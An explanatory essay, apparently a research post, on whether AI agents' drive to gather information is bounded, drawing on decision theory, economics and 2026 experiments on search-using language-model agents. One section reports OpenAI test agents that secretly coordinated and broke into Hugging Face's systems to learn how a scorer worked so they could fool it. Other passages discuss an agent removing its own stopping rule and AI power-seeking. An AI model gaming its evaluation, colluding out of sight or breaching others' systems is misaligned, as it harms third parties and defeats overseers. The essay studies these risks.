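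An agent has to plan several steps ahead to see this kind of value. Cohen and colleagues built such planning into Inq, an agent that explores when it expects to learn. Exploring well sometimes takes many exploratory actions in a row, so Inq considers "expeditions" of every length, though it follows the longer ones less often.

The reply about combinations of tests answers the objection as long as some possible set of results would make the agent act. It fails if the agent can no longer correct a mistake, for instance because it has run out of wire, or if all the tests share the same flaw. If the agent's ruler is a millimetre too short, measuring the paperclips with it a thousand more times won't reveal that they are the wrong length. The agent would have a reason to build a different ruler, and perhaps a laboratory to compare rulers in, but no reason to repeat the old measurement. So Bostrom's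 agent might need new kinds of test as well as more tests, and further testing would be worth nothing if it ran out of both.

### What any cost does

Bostrom's example depends on his condition that testing has no relevant cost. If each of the original inspections cost a penny, the agent would stop after two, because the third is worth only 0.9p. If each cost a millionth of a penny, it would stop after eight.

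The mathematics of such stopping rules goes back to the statistician Abraham Wald. Nguyen, Wainwright and Jordan, in *On optimal quantization rules for some problems in sequential decentralized detection*, review the case of an agent that must decide which of two hypotheses is true, for example whether a batch is sound or faulty. A wrong decision costs 1 and each test costs c. As with the two boxes, the best rule is to continue until the balance of evidence passes a limit in one direction or the other. If c is small and the tests are equally good at revealing either hypothesis, the expected cost of the tests and mistakes together is roughly

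c · ln(1/c) / D,

where D is the divergence between the two hypotheses, as in the bandit problem. For a test that is right 90% of the time, D is about 1.76. If a test costs a thousandth as much as a mistake, the agent needs about four tests on average. If it costs a trillionth as much, the agent needs about 16. *Instance-dependent sequential limits as an exact information ledger* (2026) restates a result by the statistician Herman Chernoff that extends this to agents that choose each test in the light of earlier results. Such an agent can reduce the constant in the formula, but as tests get cheaper, its costs still can't fall faster than c · ln(1/c) if it is to do well in every possible state.

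A positive cost therefore ends the testing, usually soon, but only if it is a cost to the agent. An agent that cares only about its 32 paperclips attaches no value to the electricity it uses or to what other people might have done with it. A high electricity bill would not stop it unless paying the bill made the paperclips less likely to exist.

But some costs arise from the goal itself. Suppose each inspection also has a one in a million chance of starting a fire that would destroy the workshop and the paperclips for good. The fourth inspection adds nine in a million to the chance of success, so it is worth the risk. The fifth adds less than one in a million, so the agent stops after four, even if it values nothing besides paperclips. It would still have a reason to make the inspections safer, and each tenfold reduction in the risk would justify one more.

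A second goal can have the same effect. If the agent also wanted to make as many staples as possible, further tests would take time away from making them. It would stop testing when its effort achieved more elsewhere, as Omohundro's resource balance principle requires. Adding an open-ended goal could therefore stop the endless checking, though the agent would then keep making staples indefinitely. An agent with one small goal is the most exposed to Bostrom's problem, because no other goal competes for its effort.

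### Good enough, or out of time

An obvious remedy is to make the agent satisfice, which means looking for a good enough result instead of the best one. Its designers could tell it to stop once it was 99.9% confident of having 32 sound paperclips. In the example with no false alarms, each additional 9 in that figure would take only one more inspection. *Active Sequential Hypothesis Testing with Non-Homogeneous Costs* (2025) notes that the number of tests typically grows with the logarithm of 1/δ, where δ is the chance of error the agent will accept. It also warns that some cheap tests can't separate the hypotheses at all, and others need so many repetitions that one expensive test would have cost less.

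The agent can stop when its confidence reaches 99.9%, without forming any belief about that confidence. It doesn't have to check whether it really is 99.9% confident, or whether it is confident of that. Similarly, the switch in an electric kettle cuts the power when enough steam reaches it, without anyone first confirming that the water is boiling.

The wording of the rule matters more. If it tells the agent to choose any plan with at least a 99.9% chance of success, a plan that includes a million years of testing also qualifies. To exclude such a plan, the rule would have to favour plans that use fewer resources, or require the agent to stop. A requirement to stop may not last if the designers have added it to an agent that still seeks the highest possible chance of success, because if the agent could rewrite its own program, removing the requirement would improve its chances. If the threshold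 is part of the goal itself, the agent has no such reason to remove it, because confidence above 99.9% adds nothing. But if the goal is confidence that it has made the paperclips, rather than the paperclips themselves, the agent might do better by altering its beliefs than by inspecting anything.

A time limit works differently. If the goal is to have 32 sound paperclips at midnight, no correction can help after midnight, so further tests have no value, even if the agent is still unsure whether it succeeded. Before midnight, it may test as intensively as it can, with a thousand inspectors instead of one. If its clock might be fast, the deadline may not have passed when the clock shows midnight, so an agent with nothing else to do might still run a few more tests.

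An agent that must make 32 paperclips as soon as possible has a reason to put off testing until it has made them. Once they exist, it can test them for ever unless it also has a deadline. Caring less about later years does little to limit this testing. Bostrom makes this point about an agent that launches spaceships to gather resources. The resources that a ship will bring in a hundred million years count for almost nothing today, but so do the resources needed to launch it then. The same applies to a future test, provided that its benefits come soon after the agent runs it.

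Now suppose the deadline recurs, so that the agent must deliver 32 sound paperclips every year. Once a year ends, the agent can do nothing more about that year's batch, and its effort is better spent on the next one, so it needs only a modest amount of information each year. But if the years never end, the total it needs has no limit, even though each year's goal is as small as before.

The table compares these goals for agents that do not discount the future, in a world whose laws stay the same. The amounts include raw test results.

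| Goal | Total worth of information | Total amount worth acquiring |
|---|---|---|
| As much good cheesecake as possible, from a fixed number of galaxies | Bounded | Bounded |
| The same, from supplies that never stop growing | Unbounded | Can be unbounded, but takes a shrinking share of the supplies |
| Knowledge of a fixed world's laws, starting from beliefs with finite entropy | Bounded | Bounded |
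| 32 paperclips, with free tests and nothing else to do | Bounded | Unbounded |
| 32 paperclips, at any fixed cost per test | Bounded | Bounded |
| 32 paperclips by midnight | Bounded | Bounded |
| 32 paperclips every year, for ever | Unbounded | Unbounded |

The agent with free tests keeps searching even though it has very little to gain, because the limit is on the combined value of all its tests. It decides whether to run another by comparing the value of further testing with that of its alternatives. In the first version of the example, the tests together could never be worth more than £1, and ten inspections would already have secured nearly all of that. If the only alternative is to do nothing, a gain of a billionth of a penny is enough to justify another inspection.

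## Information compared with compute, matter and energy

Information saturates while compute (computing power), matter and energy do not, but only for some uses of these resources. For example, an agent that keeps inspecting its 32 paperclips learns almost nothing more, but it can go on using steel, electricity and computers to inspect them. If the contrast held for every use, a limit on learning would offer little reassurance, because the agent would still want everything else without limit.

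### What a goal uses up

A paperclip factory uses up wire to make paperclips. It may also have a camera pointed at the cutting machine, but the camera helps only by improving decisions about where to cut.

Suppose the factory has 100 tonnes of wire and loses a tenth of it to badly placed cuts. Each extra tonne of wire would give it another 0.9 tonnes of paperclips. A better camera, a faster computer to plan the cuts and the electricity to run them can together save at most the 10 tonnes now wasted. Anything that helps only by improving a decision, as evidence does, can add no more than the gain from making that decision perfectly, so more of it adds nothing once the decision can't be improved.

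Whether the drive to acquire a resource is bounded depends on how the agent uses the resource, not on what the resource is. Steel can improve decisions when it is part of a telescope, and a machine whose final goal is to calculate the decimals of pi uses up computing in pursuing that goal directly. Bostrom expects that mature technology could convert matter and energy to serve almost any goal, such as by building extra computers to run additional simulated lives. An agent that valued such lives would have as much use for another computer as the factory has for another tonne of wire.

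He also mentions backup systems and defences, which protect what the agent already has. If an agent has a 1% chance of losing everything, all the defences it could build are together worth at most 1% of what it stands to lose. But like the tests on the paperclips, they may never bring the risk to exactly zero, so a little more defence may always be worth something.

### When more matter is worth little

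An agent's demand for a resource can saturate even when its goal uses that resource up. An agent that wants 32 paperclips, and is sure it has them, has no use for more wire.

In *Risk-averse preferences as an AGI safety technique*, a talk on joint work with Carl Shulman, Salamon considered agents that want copies of a particular genome, up to a maximum of n. If n is small enough that a trillionth of the universe could make them all, the agent prefers a guaranteed trillionth to a 10% chance of the whole universe. If n is as many copies as the universe could hold, the gamble has an expected value a hundred billion times higher than the guaranteed trillionth, so the agent takes it. Salamon concluded that the drive for resources Omohundro described is general but "sublinear", meaning that a thousand times the resources is usually worth less than a thousand times as much to the agent.

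Shulman's *Risk-averse preferences as AGI safety technique* made the stronger claim that, apart from a narrow class of exceptions, agents with diverse goals will be risk-averse about resources, preferring a modest amount they can count on to a gamble on a huge one. Designers could also aim for such preferences. Shulman's *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks* (2010) suggested building systems whose demand for resources people could satisfy with a small amount.

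*Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) develops the idea with an explicit formula. An AI with w dollars would have a utility of

u(w) = 1 − e^(−0.01w).

Each further $69 halves the utility the AI can still gain from money. The first $394 provides 98% of its maximum possible utility, so it would prefer a 51% chance of $394 to a 50% chance of taking over the universe. It is less certain that training can produce such an AI. According to the essay, caution learned on small gambles may not carry over to a real opportunity to seize power, although in early experiments much of it carried over to hypothetical gambles with enormous stakes.

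The value of money to this AI saturates, as the value of metal detector readings does. Its total value is bounded, but the AI would keep collecting dollars if they were free and it had nothing else to do.

The same reasoning applies to matter in Bostrom's argument that acquiring more could become easy enough to be worthwhile despite steeply declining returns. He expects this because of von Neumann probes, spaceships that build copies of themselves from the materials they find. The agent would need to build and launch only one successful probe, whether its descendants settled ten star systems or ten billion, so even resources of marginal value would be worth acquiring.

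He acknowledges that the argument has conditions. An agent without such technology may find that expansion takes too many resources, and one that starts late may find that its competitors have taken everything within reach. But the argument applies to information as well as matter. If a probe's descendants can mine a distant planet using almost no resources, they can photograph it just as easily, and an agent might store the photographs on the slight chance that they prove useful.

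### One fact, any number of factories

Information differs from matter in an important way because it is what economists call non-rival, meaning that one person's use of it leaves it fully available to others. If a fact about how to cut wire eliminates 10 tonnes of waste in a factory with 100 tonnes of wire, it saves 1,000 tonnes across a hundred such factories, and nobody has to discover it again.

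In the metal detector example, with £100 at stake and readings at £1 each, an agent that decides in advance how many to buy should buy seven. If there were a hundred pairs of boxes, with £100 in each pair and the money always on the same side, one set of readings would serve all hundred choices. The agent should then buy only 25 readings, so its spending on information rises from £7 to £25 while the prize rises from £100 to £10,000. If the side were instead chosen independently for each pair, the agent would need seven readings per pair, or 700 in all.

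A larger operation doesn't always need so little extra information. Arrow (1986), in *The Demand for Information and the Distribution of Income*, studied an investor who bets on an unknown quantity and can first pay for observations of it. The observations cost the same whether she goes on to invest £1,000 or £1 million, but their value depends on how much she invests. In Arrow's model, her final wealth is proportional to

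(A − C) √H,

where A is her initial wealth, C is what she spends on observations, and H is the precision of her knowledge, which rises in proportion to the number of observations. An investor who starts out knowing almost nothing does best by spending a third of her wealth on information. If she were a hundred times richer, she would buy a hundred times as many observations.

The difference comes from what each agent can do with greater precision. The agent with the boxes has only two actions, and after 25 readings it almost never picks the wrong one. Arrow's investor can concentrate her bets on a narrower range as she learns more, and her winnings have no upper limit in the model. But a hundred times as many observations give her only about 3.3 more bits about the quantity. Her spending grows in proportion to her wealth, while the information she gets from it grows only logarithmically.

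Arrow did not find the exact figures credible, because they imply that someone with a hundred times as much to invest earns ten times the rate of return. He suggested that rich people's time is more valuable, so learning costs them more, and that observations can remove only part of the uncertainty. Both factors would make his investor more like the agent with the boxes.

Scale and information can also increase the demand for each other. Suppose a discovery costs £1 million and would save each factory £50,000. A firm with ten factories should not pay for it, but a firm with a hundred would come out £4 million ahead. Once the firm has the discovery, every new factory is £50,000 more profitable, so it has more reason to build. Wilson (1975), in *Informational Economies of Scale*, showed with several examples that this can leave a firm's best size unlimited, even when large factories are no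 more efficient than small ones at physical production.

An agent that has learned everything it needs may therefore want matter more than it did before, and so have more reason to expand. Once the superintelligence has found its best cheesecake recipe, it has no further use for experiments, but each galaxy is worth more to it because it can turn the galaxy into better cheesecake.

Knowledge is non-rival, but this advantage is partly offset because much of it applies only to particular tasks or places. Understanding AI's *Why I'm not afraid of superintelligent AI taking over the world*, an article by a technology journalist, points out that computing power can move from one task to another, whereas knowing a lot about French literature won't help anyone design a rocket. Much useful knowledge is also local, such as where a particular pipe runs or what a particular customer wants, so a fact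 learned at one factory is useful at others only if they are alike in the relevant way.

| Resource | Does using it exhaust it? | Can many projects use it at once? | Can it serve an unrelated task afterwards? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fact | No | Yes | Rarely |
| A computer | Only through wear | Only by sharing its time | Yes |
| Energy | Yes | No | No |
| Matter | It is tied up, not destroyed | No | Yes, after recycling |

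An agent that often takes on new kinds of tasks will keep needing new facts, even if it never buys another computer. One that repeats a single task on a growing scale needs few new facts but more and more matter.

### Questions that need computing, not looking

Some questions need no observation because their answers depend only on mathematics. One example is the Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859 and concerns the pattern of the prime numbers. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence research, suggested that a machine built to settle it might take over the Earth's resources to make more powerful computers. The machine would gain at most one bit of information about the hypothesis, which is either true or false.

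But no amount of computing is certain to be enough. If the hypothesis is false, a long enough search will find a counterexample. If it is true, a search for counterexamples will never end, and the machine needs a proof instead. The shortest proof might be too long for a computer the size of the Earth to find, or no proof might exist.

The usual mathematics of information doesn't account for the work of computing an answer. It treats an agent as already knowing every logical consequence of what it knows, so an ideal agent would gain no information from the answer and would need no resources to get it. A real machine has to work the answer out. The answer contains at most one bit of information, and its worth can't exceed the value of being correct once, but there is no limit to the resources the machine might use to get it.

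The machine, like the agent that cares only about its 32 paperclips, ignores any downside that doesn't reduce its chance of success. It would have a reason to convert another continent into computers if that raised its chance from 50% to 50.0001%, unless people were likely to switch it off in response. A human mathematician who wanted the same bit of information would have other needs, such as eating, and would interrupt the work to meet them.

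Extra computing power can have steeply declining returns long before it becomes worthless. A chess program that already plays perfectly can't gain from a faster computer. But a typical position has about 35 legal moves, so a program that considers every possibility must do about 35 times as much work to look one move further ahead, and a thousand times the computing power lets it look less than two moves further. To follow every line through a game of 80 moves, counting both players' moves, it would have to examine about 10¹²³ lines, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Good programs discard most lines without examining them, but they are still far from the point where more computing power would stop helping. An agent that cared only about chess would therefore have a limited need for compute in principle, but it might never reach that limit.

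Most practical questions need both computing and observation, and each can partly replace the other. Understanding AI gives the example of Thomas Edison, who tested 1,600 materials to find a good light bulb filament. The article argues that such trial and error would slow down even a superintelligence, because thinking alone can't reveal how an untested material will behave. Bostrom, quoted in the article, replies that a smarter designer could search a huge range of possible designs for one that would work whatever the unmeasured quantities turned out to be. He compares such a design to Lego bricks, which click into place without anyone measuring them.

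This seems right for some designs, but robustness usually takes extra resources. A builder who does not know how strong the steel is can make every beam twice as thick. If the extra steel costs £1,000 and testing its strength costs £2,000, thicker beams are cheaper for one building. For a thousand similar buildings using the same steel, the extra steel would cost £1 million, while the test would still cost £2,000. So an agent with plenty of matter may need less information for a single project, but it loses more by not gathering information as its operations grow.

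### Whether ideas run out

How long an agent has reason to keep learning also depends on how many useful ideas there are and how hard they are to find. In *Recombinant Growth*, Weitzman (1998) modelled new ideas as combinations of old ones, much as a plant-breeding station develops new varieties by crossing existing ones. A hundred ideas can form 4,950 pairs, and if every pair produced a new idea, the next round would offer more than 12 million pairs. Weitzman concluded that growth is ultimately limited less by the ability to generate new ideas than by the ability to process potential ones into usable form.

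On this view, there are always more combinations of ideas to try, but the labour, laboratories and computing needed to try them are limited. An agent that kept finding worthwhile combinations would continue to have a use for information, and therefore for compute. However, the number of combinations doesn't show that enough of them are worthwhile, since most pairs of ideas, like most mixtures of two random ingredients, are useless.

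The historical record suggests that progress is taking more research effort. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) compared the rate of improvement in various industries with the number of researchers needed to produce it. For decades, chip makers have doubled the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, but each doubling now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. In a 2017 version of the paper, they calculated that research effort across the American economy had risen 23-fold since the 1930s, while productivity growth per researcher had fallen by a factor of 41.

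Research productivity has fallen across the whole economy, as well as for individual products. The economy-wide decline matters because people could keep inventing new kinds of product even as each existing one became harder to improve, as electric power followed steam and the semiconductor followed the internal combustion engine. If new products had made up for the decline in this way, research across the whole economy would have stayed as productive as before.

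These figures measure ideas by percentage improvements, so a researcher who once raised output from 100 to 101 must now raise it from, say, 1,000 to 1,010 to count as equally productive. Bloom and colleagues say a more accurate title for their paper might have asked whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve. *Ideas getting harder to find does not imply stagnation*, a draft essay, cautions against a gloomier reading, since growth can continue if research effort rises fast enough to offset each researcher's falling productivity.

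Whether an agent should keep doing research depends on how fast its operations grow. Suppose each discovery raises output by 1% but takes 5% more effort than the one before, and the first is worth ten times the effort it takes. If the agent has a fixed number of factories, it should stop after 60 discoveries, when its output has risen by about 82%. If it adds 4% more factories between one discovery and the next, the value of each discovery rises slightly faster than the effort required, and the agent never has a reason to stop. Ideas are non-rival, meaning every factory can use the same one, so acquiring more matter can keep research worthwhile even as ideas become harder to find.

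AI could ease the limit Weitzman described, because it could sort through far more candidate ideas than people can. It could also add to the number of researchers, since copying a program is much easier than training a scientist. But every copy needs a computer to run on, so demand for ideas would become demand for hardware and electricity. If the historical pattern continues, a single large increase in research effort would speed up progress only for a while, because the 23-fold increase since the 1930s did not produce faster growth.

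The American figures end in 2014, before AI systems did much research, so they can't show whether AI will make each unit of research effort more productive. AI has more room to raise productivity in fields like mathematics, where finding an idea mainly takes computing, than in fields like crop research, where someone has to wait for plants to grow.

### When little is left to invent

Physics limits some kinds of improvement. If a factory uses 50 times the minimum energy that its process requires, about 390 successive savings of 1% would bring its energy use down to that minimum, and no later discovery could reduce it further. An agent reaches technological maturity when it has found nearly all the technology that could be useful to it. Endless further combinations may remain, but none would be much better than what the agent already has.

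Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017), in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, imagine civilisations that have reached this state, and suppose that a million years of development ought to be enough. Such civilisations have mostly "seen it all" and would gain little from further exploration, but they would still want energy, because nearly every goal benefits from more computing. Erasing one bit of computer memory takes at least

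kT ln 2

joules, where T is the temperature in kelvins and k is a physical constant, about 1.38 × 10⁻²³. At the present temperature of empty space, about 3 kelvins, a joule is enough for roughly 3.5 × 10²² erasures. As the universe expands and cools, the same joule will eventually be enough for about 10³⁰ times as many. Sandberg and colleagues therefore suggest that an advanced civilisation might gather its resources early and then lie dormant for a very long time before using them. Other researchers dispute that waiting would bring this gain.

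In this scenario, the need for information about nature nearly disappears while the need for energy remains. This contrast depends partly on Sandberg and colleagues' assumption that nearly all goals benefit from more resources. Salamon's agents show that the benefit can be tiny. A civilisation that wanted 32 paperclips would have little reason to wait for a colder universe. Even in a colder universe, erasing a bit will always take some energy, because space will never cool below a certain temperature. A civilisation with finite resources can therefore perform only finitely many erasures. Its storage is also finite. Sandberg and colleagues estimate that all the matter in a supercluster, a vast group of galaxies, could store about 10⁶⁹ bits.

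Even a mature civilisation would have to check for breakdowns. Sandberg and colleagues also allow that some exploration might continue while the rest of the civilisation lay dormant, with the results reported to it at the end.

An agent also can't be certain that it has reached maturity, and for some goals a very small doubt matters a great deal. Salamon considers an agent that wants far more copies of its genome than the known universe could hold. Suppose it assigns a probability of 10⁻²⁰ to some strange physics, such as a wormhole, giving it room for 10²⁰⁰ copies. The expected number of copies from that possibility is 10¹⁸⁰, so the agent would devote everything it had to investigating it. It would turn matter into equipment for physics experiments instead of copies. Extra matter would be worth less and less to it, because a billion times as much equipment doesn't make an experiment a billion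 times more likely to succeed. This agent's need for matter would depend on its need for information. An agent that wanted only as many copies as one galaxy could hold would have no reason to look for the wormhole once it had the galaxy.

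## When present AI agents stop looking for information

Today's language models have no built-in rule for stopping when more information is not worth the effort of getting it. When they search and when they stop depends on their training and instructions, so only experiments can show whether they gather information in proportion to its usefulness. In these experiments, a model usually receives a question and some tools, such as a search engine, and at each step either uses a tool or gives its answer.

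*From Search to Decision* (2026), a survey of how training affects agents' search behaviour, distinguishes three abilities: recognising uncertainty, deciding to search, and estimating whether a search is worth doing. An agent can be good at one of these and bad at another.

### Searching too much

According to *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026), models made an average of 0.62 searches per question when 0.36 would have been enough, an excess of about 70% but only a quarter of a search. Extra searches can also do harm. When the limit on searches rose from 0 to 19, the accuracy of OpenAI's o4-mini at recognising unanswerable questions fell from 52.3% to 46.3%. This is consistent with Good's theorem, which assumes an agent that can ignore whatever doesn't help.

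*Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (Zhang, Wan et al., 2026) tested whether agents act on their own assessment of what they find. Seven agents, based on Qwen, Llama and Claude models, were given questions that required combining two facts, and each could take eight actions. In some runs the search tool was broken and returned paragraphs about something else. After each result, the researchers asked the model whether the result was useful. They asked on a separate copy of the conversation so that the question couldn't influence what the agent did next.

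Every model whose judgments the researchers recorded judged the broken tool's results useless at least 97% of the time. Yet after five useless results in a row, five of the seven agents stopped to answer on at most 7% of questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 reached this point on 284 questions and answered only one of them. When forced to answer at that point, it got 114 right from memory.

This behaviour is more reasonable than it looks, because the basic instructions mentioned neither the limit on actions nor that an unanswered question would count as wrong. The agent had been told of no penalty for searching, so it had little reason to stop. When Zhang and colleagues stated the limit, the smaller models mostly waited until their last action to answer. When the researchers doubled the limit to 16 actions, these models waited until the sixteenth. The extra searches didn't help, but they still carried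 no penalty.

Zhang and colleagues ran a better test by telling the agents that they would lose 0.05 points for each tool call and earn 1 point for a correct answer. The three smallest models still waited until the last action to stop. A larger one, Qwen3-32B, began to base its decision to stop partly on its own judgments. Claude Haiku 4.5 now answered 98.5% of questions when the tool was broken throughout, and its average success across all the conditions rose from 52% to 66%. However, its new instructions also stated the limit and allowed answers from memory, so the penalty may not explain the whole change. Haiku searched less, but its decision to stop still didn't depend on how the search was going. At any given step, it was no more likely to stop if the tool had failed from the start than if the failures had begun with the third result.

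Claude Sonnet 5 was the only model that, unprompted, based its decision to stop partly on the evidence. Most of the detailed tests used much smaller models, so the results may understate what the best current models can do.

### Stopping too early

Turning on a model's reasoning mode, which lets it think at length before acting, can make it stop retrying a broken tool, but it can also make it give up on a tool that would have recovered. When the tool was broken throughout, Qwen3-32B answered 97% of questions from memory with reasoning on, compared with 11% with it off. When the tool recovered after two failures, the model with reasoning on still answered 47% of questions before it had received any real result.

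*EcoAgent-Bench* (Wu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) found that agents that could see the price of every tool sometimes bought too much information and sometimes too little. A local search cost 18 units, reading a document 22, a deep research tool 260 and help from a person 520. Each task also had a stated budget. On the 72 tasks where a cheap search was enough, Anthropic's Sonnet exceeded its budget 74% of the time and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro 99%. Another 115 tasks required deep research, which the budget allowed. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 never bought it, and on 45 of these tasks it declined to answer for lack of evidence.

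Wu and colleagues then gave GPT-5.4 three different budgets, of which only the two higher ones were large enough for deep research. The share of tasks on which it used deep research rose from zero to only 3%.

Agents may also neglect useful information they have already found. *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* (2026) planted task solutions in the agents' environments. The agents regularly came across these solutions but did not use them, and further training on a narrow set of tasks made this worse. If these agents had a general drive for information, it did not extend to using what they found.

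### Prices, stakes and training

*Calibrate-Then-Act* (Ding, Tomlin and Durrett, 2026) varied the penalty for looking things up more finely. Its agent, Qwen3-8B, could answer a factual question from memory or look it up first. Looking it up multiplied the reward for a correct answer by a factor between 0.1 and 0.65. An agent that always looked things up would be right 58% of the time, so if looking up halves the reward, it is worthwhile only when the agent has less than a 29% chance of being right from memory. If looking up cuts the reward to a fifth, the threshold is 12%.

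With reasoning off, Qwen3-8B looked up information for 97.7% of questions, almost regardless of the penalty for doing so. With reasoning on, it looked up information for 61.4%, but responded only weakly to the penalty. It became much more responsive when Ding and colleagues gave it an estimate of its chance of answering correctly from memory, although its average reward rose only from 0.283 to 0.293.

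In a simpler game, exactly one of three boxes contained a prize, and checking a box before choosing reduced the prize's value. When the model was given the odds for each box, it followed the best possible strategy in 94% of games. Without the odds it did so in 23%, but that comparison is unfair because the best strategy depends on them. The 20% it achieved when it had the odds but could not reason first is more revealing. So even a small model can weigh the benefit of checking against the loss in prize value if it has the odds and can reason first, but it seldom works out the odds for itself.

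Training can improve an agent's decisions about when to stop looking for information, or it can leave the agent with a fixed habit. Ding and colleagues trained a model on a programming task with reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns reward. The reward included a penalty for each test, but the trained model always tested something before running its code, whatever the relative penalties. *Verifiable Hidden Dynamics Play* (2026) gives a more encouraging example, in which an agent loses points for inspecting options before it chooses one. The untrained model found the best option early, but inspected all 14, lost 134 points doing so and finished with −40.71. After training, the model stopped after eight inspections, which used 27 points, chose the same option and finished with 66.29. In another example, the untrained model chose too soon, and the trained one inspected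 everything first. These are individual examples rather than averages, but they suggest that training can correct both stopping too late and stopping too early.

There is less evidence on whether agents look harder when more is at stake. The experiments on prices and budgets can't show this, because they kept the value of a correct answer the same. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Value of Information* that existing methods for deciding when an agent should ask its user a question either need tuning for each task or ignore the stakes. Their method estimates the benefit of each question and subtracts the burden on the user. It did as well as or better than the best hand-tuned alternatives, by up to 1.36 points of utility where that burden was high. This shows that adding the calculation helps, but not how sensitive the models were to stakes without it.

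### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents undergoing a test at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, which evaluates AI systems, examined why in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), with help from a researcher at Redwood Research.

Each agent had to break into a target program through one specified weakness and retrieve a piece of data, the "flag", as proof. The test's designers estimate that 30–40% of the targets are impossible to break into that way. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents that it intended to keep isolated. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of those joined the attack. Around 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

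The agents had already worked out how to produce the flags without solving the tasks. But after reading a paper about the test, they believed that the automated scorer would also check how they had obtained the flags. They wanted to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it, and hoped that data at Hugging Face would contain clues. METR judged that learning about the scorer mattered more to the agents than stealing solutions, since many were already confident that their tasks had none.

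Given what the agents believed, the information was decision-relevant because it could have changed what they submitted. But it was useless because, as METR understands it, OpenAI never implemented the check, and the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they had. A mistaken belief can therefore justify a very large search for useless information.

The burden of the search also fell mostly on others. The agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but this deterred few of them. Of the 533 that had been exchanging messages for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% joined in.

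### Why the agents wanted it

One explanation is that the agents sought the information only as a means to another goal. This fits their choice of what to look for and the behaviour of one leading coordinator, which hoped that Hugging Face's systems were connected to its own target and seemed to lose interest when other agents found no connection. But its record ends soon afterwards, so it may have run out of time instead. Overall activity also fell when the attack produced nothing relevant to the scorer. However, a large share of the agents had just stopped running, all at the same moment, probably because of some outside process, so it is unclear whether the rest would have lost interest anyway.

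Another possibility is that the agents joined out of a habit formed in training. According to OpenAI, agents had been using unsanctioned message boards during training since May. One researcher told METR that the agents had been trained to collaborate with one another in certain cases. An agent used to doing what other agents ask might join an attack without estimating what it would learn. The agents gave reasons for joining, but Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that a model's stated judgment may not determine its actions.

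The agents may also have been pursuing reward in any way they could. This is compatible with wanting information as a means, since an agent that cares only about its score can use what it knows about the scorer to raise it. However, some agents risked failing their own tasks to find things out for the others. That looks more like cooperation than the pursuit of their own reward, but the organisers often recruited agents that had little to lose, because they had little time left or thought they had already disqualified themselves.

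The most plausible account combines these explanations. The agents investigated the scorer to get a passing score, and trained habits of cooperation may explain why so many joined in. METR did not examine how the behaviour arose in training, so the role of cooperation is a guess. METR also relied heavily on AI systems to read roughly 1,300 very long transcripts, and it acknowledges that these systems made mistakes.

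The incident shows that present agents will sometimes go far outside their task, and harm other people, to get information they think will help them. It is much weaker evidence of a general drive. The instrumental convergence thesis is about agents with many different goals, whereas these agents all had the same kind of task and nearly all ran on the same model. They also influenced one another, so they don't count as 700 independent cases. If OpenAI launched at least 20,000 agents, at most 6% of them joined the exchange of messages, although many of the others may never have come across it.

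The circumstances also favoured endless searching. An agent with an impossible task, a large budget and no penalty for gathering information is much like Bostrom's agent with its 32 paperclips, which keeps testing because it has no better use for its resources.

### An experiment that could tell

The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that METR wants investigators of such incidents to check whether particular rounds of reinforcement learning strengthened the behaviour. Comparing copies of the model from before and after each round would test this directly.

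Researchers could also give agents difficult but solvable tasks in a sealed simulation, where they could investigate either the task or an imitation scorer, and change one condition at a time. The possible motives predict different results:

| Change | Agent wants to do the task | Agent wants a high score | Agent searches from habit |
|---|---|---|---|
| It learns exactly how the scorer works | Keeps studying the task | Stops investigating the scorer | Keeps investigating the scorer |
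| Nothing scores the result | Keeps studying the task | Loses interest in both | Keeps investigating both |
| Each search lowers the score | Changes little | Searches less | Changes little |

The agents would have to believe what the researchers told them, because an agent that doubted a description of the scorer would have reason to keep investigating. The researchers could check this by asking the agent about the scorer in a separate copy of the conversation, as Zhang and colleagues did. A habit of searching might also depend on signs that a scorer is present, in which case removing the scorer would end the searching for a different reason. To test for a general drive, the researchers would have to repeat the experiment with several models and unrelated goals, such as booking a journey or running a shop, and see whether the agents kept looking after they had learned everything that could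 help.

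## What each answer implies for power-seeking arguments

Power here means the ability to bring about a wider range of outcomes, or to bring them about more reliably. Many people who worry about advanced AI expect capable agents to seek power whatever their final goals, because power is useful for nearly any goal. Information is relevant to this argument because knowing more makes an agent more powerful, and because an agent that wants to know more may need power to find things out, as when AI agents broke into Hugging Face to learn about a scorer. Whether the need for information is bounded matters mainly to the second reason.

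### Information as a wider range of lotteries

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, the philosopher Christian Tarsney represents an agent's situation as a decision tree. The agent chooses the branch at some points, chance determines it with fixed probabilities at others, and every path ends in a final outcome. A strategy specifies which branch the agent will choose at each of its decision points, and so gives each final outcome a probability. This list of probabilities is called a lottery. The agent's power at a given point in the tree is the range of lotteries it can get from there through its choice of strategy.

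Tarsney assumes at least three possible outcomes, but the two boxes, one with £100 and one empty, are enough to show how information widens the range of probabilities an agent can achieve. An agent that has to guess has a 50% chance of getting the money whichever box it opens. With one reading from the 80% detector, it can raise that chance to 80% by opening the box the detector indicates, lower it to 20% by opening the other, or get any chance in between by randomizing between the two. After seven readings the range is about 3% to 97%, and if the agent can see the money, it is 0% to 100%. An agent that preferred the empty box would gain as much from the detector as one that wanted the money.

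Free information never shrinks this range, because an agent that has the information can still act as if it didn't. Good's theorem rests on the same reasoning, which here applies to every goal at once.

To predict what agents with unknown goals will do, Tarsney imagines drawing a utility function at random. The draw has no bias towards any outcome, excludes no pattern of utilities, and almost never produces an agent that is indifferent between all outcomes. By his Proposition 1, if one position offers every lottery that another does and more, a random agent is more likely than not to choose it. By Proposition 2, a random agent is practically certain to choose a position that extends the range of lotteries in every direction, so that an agent with any goal can do at least slightly better there.

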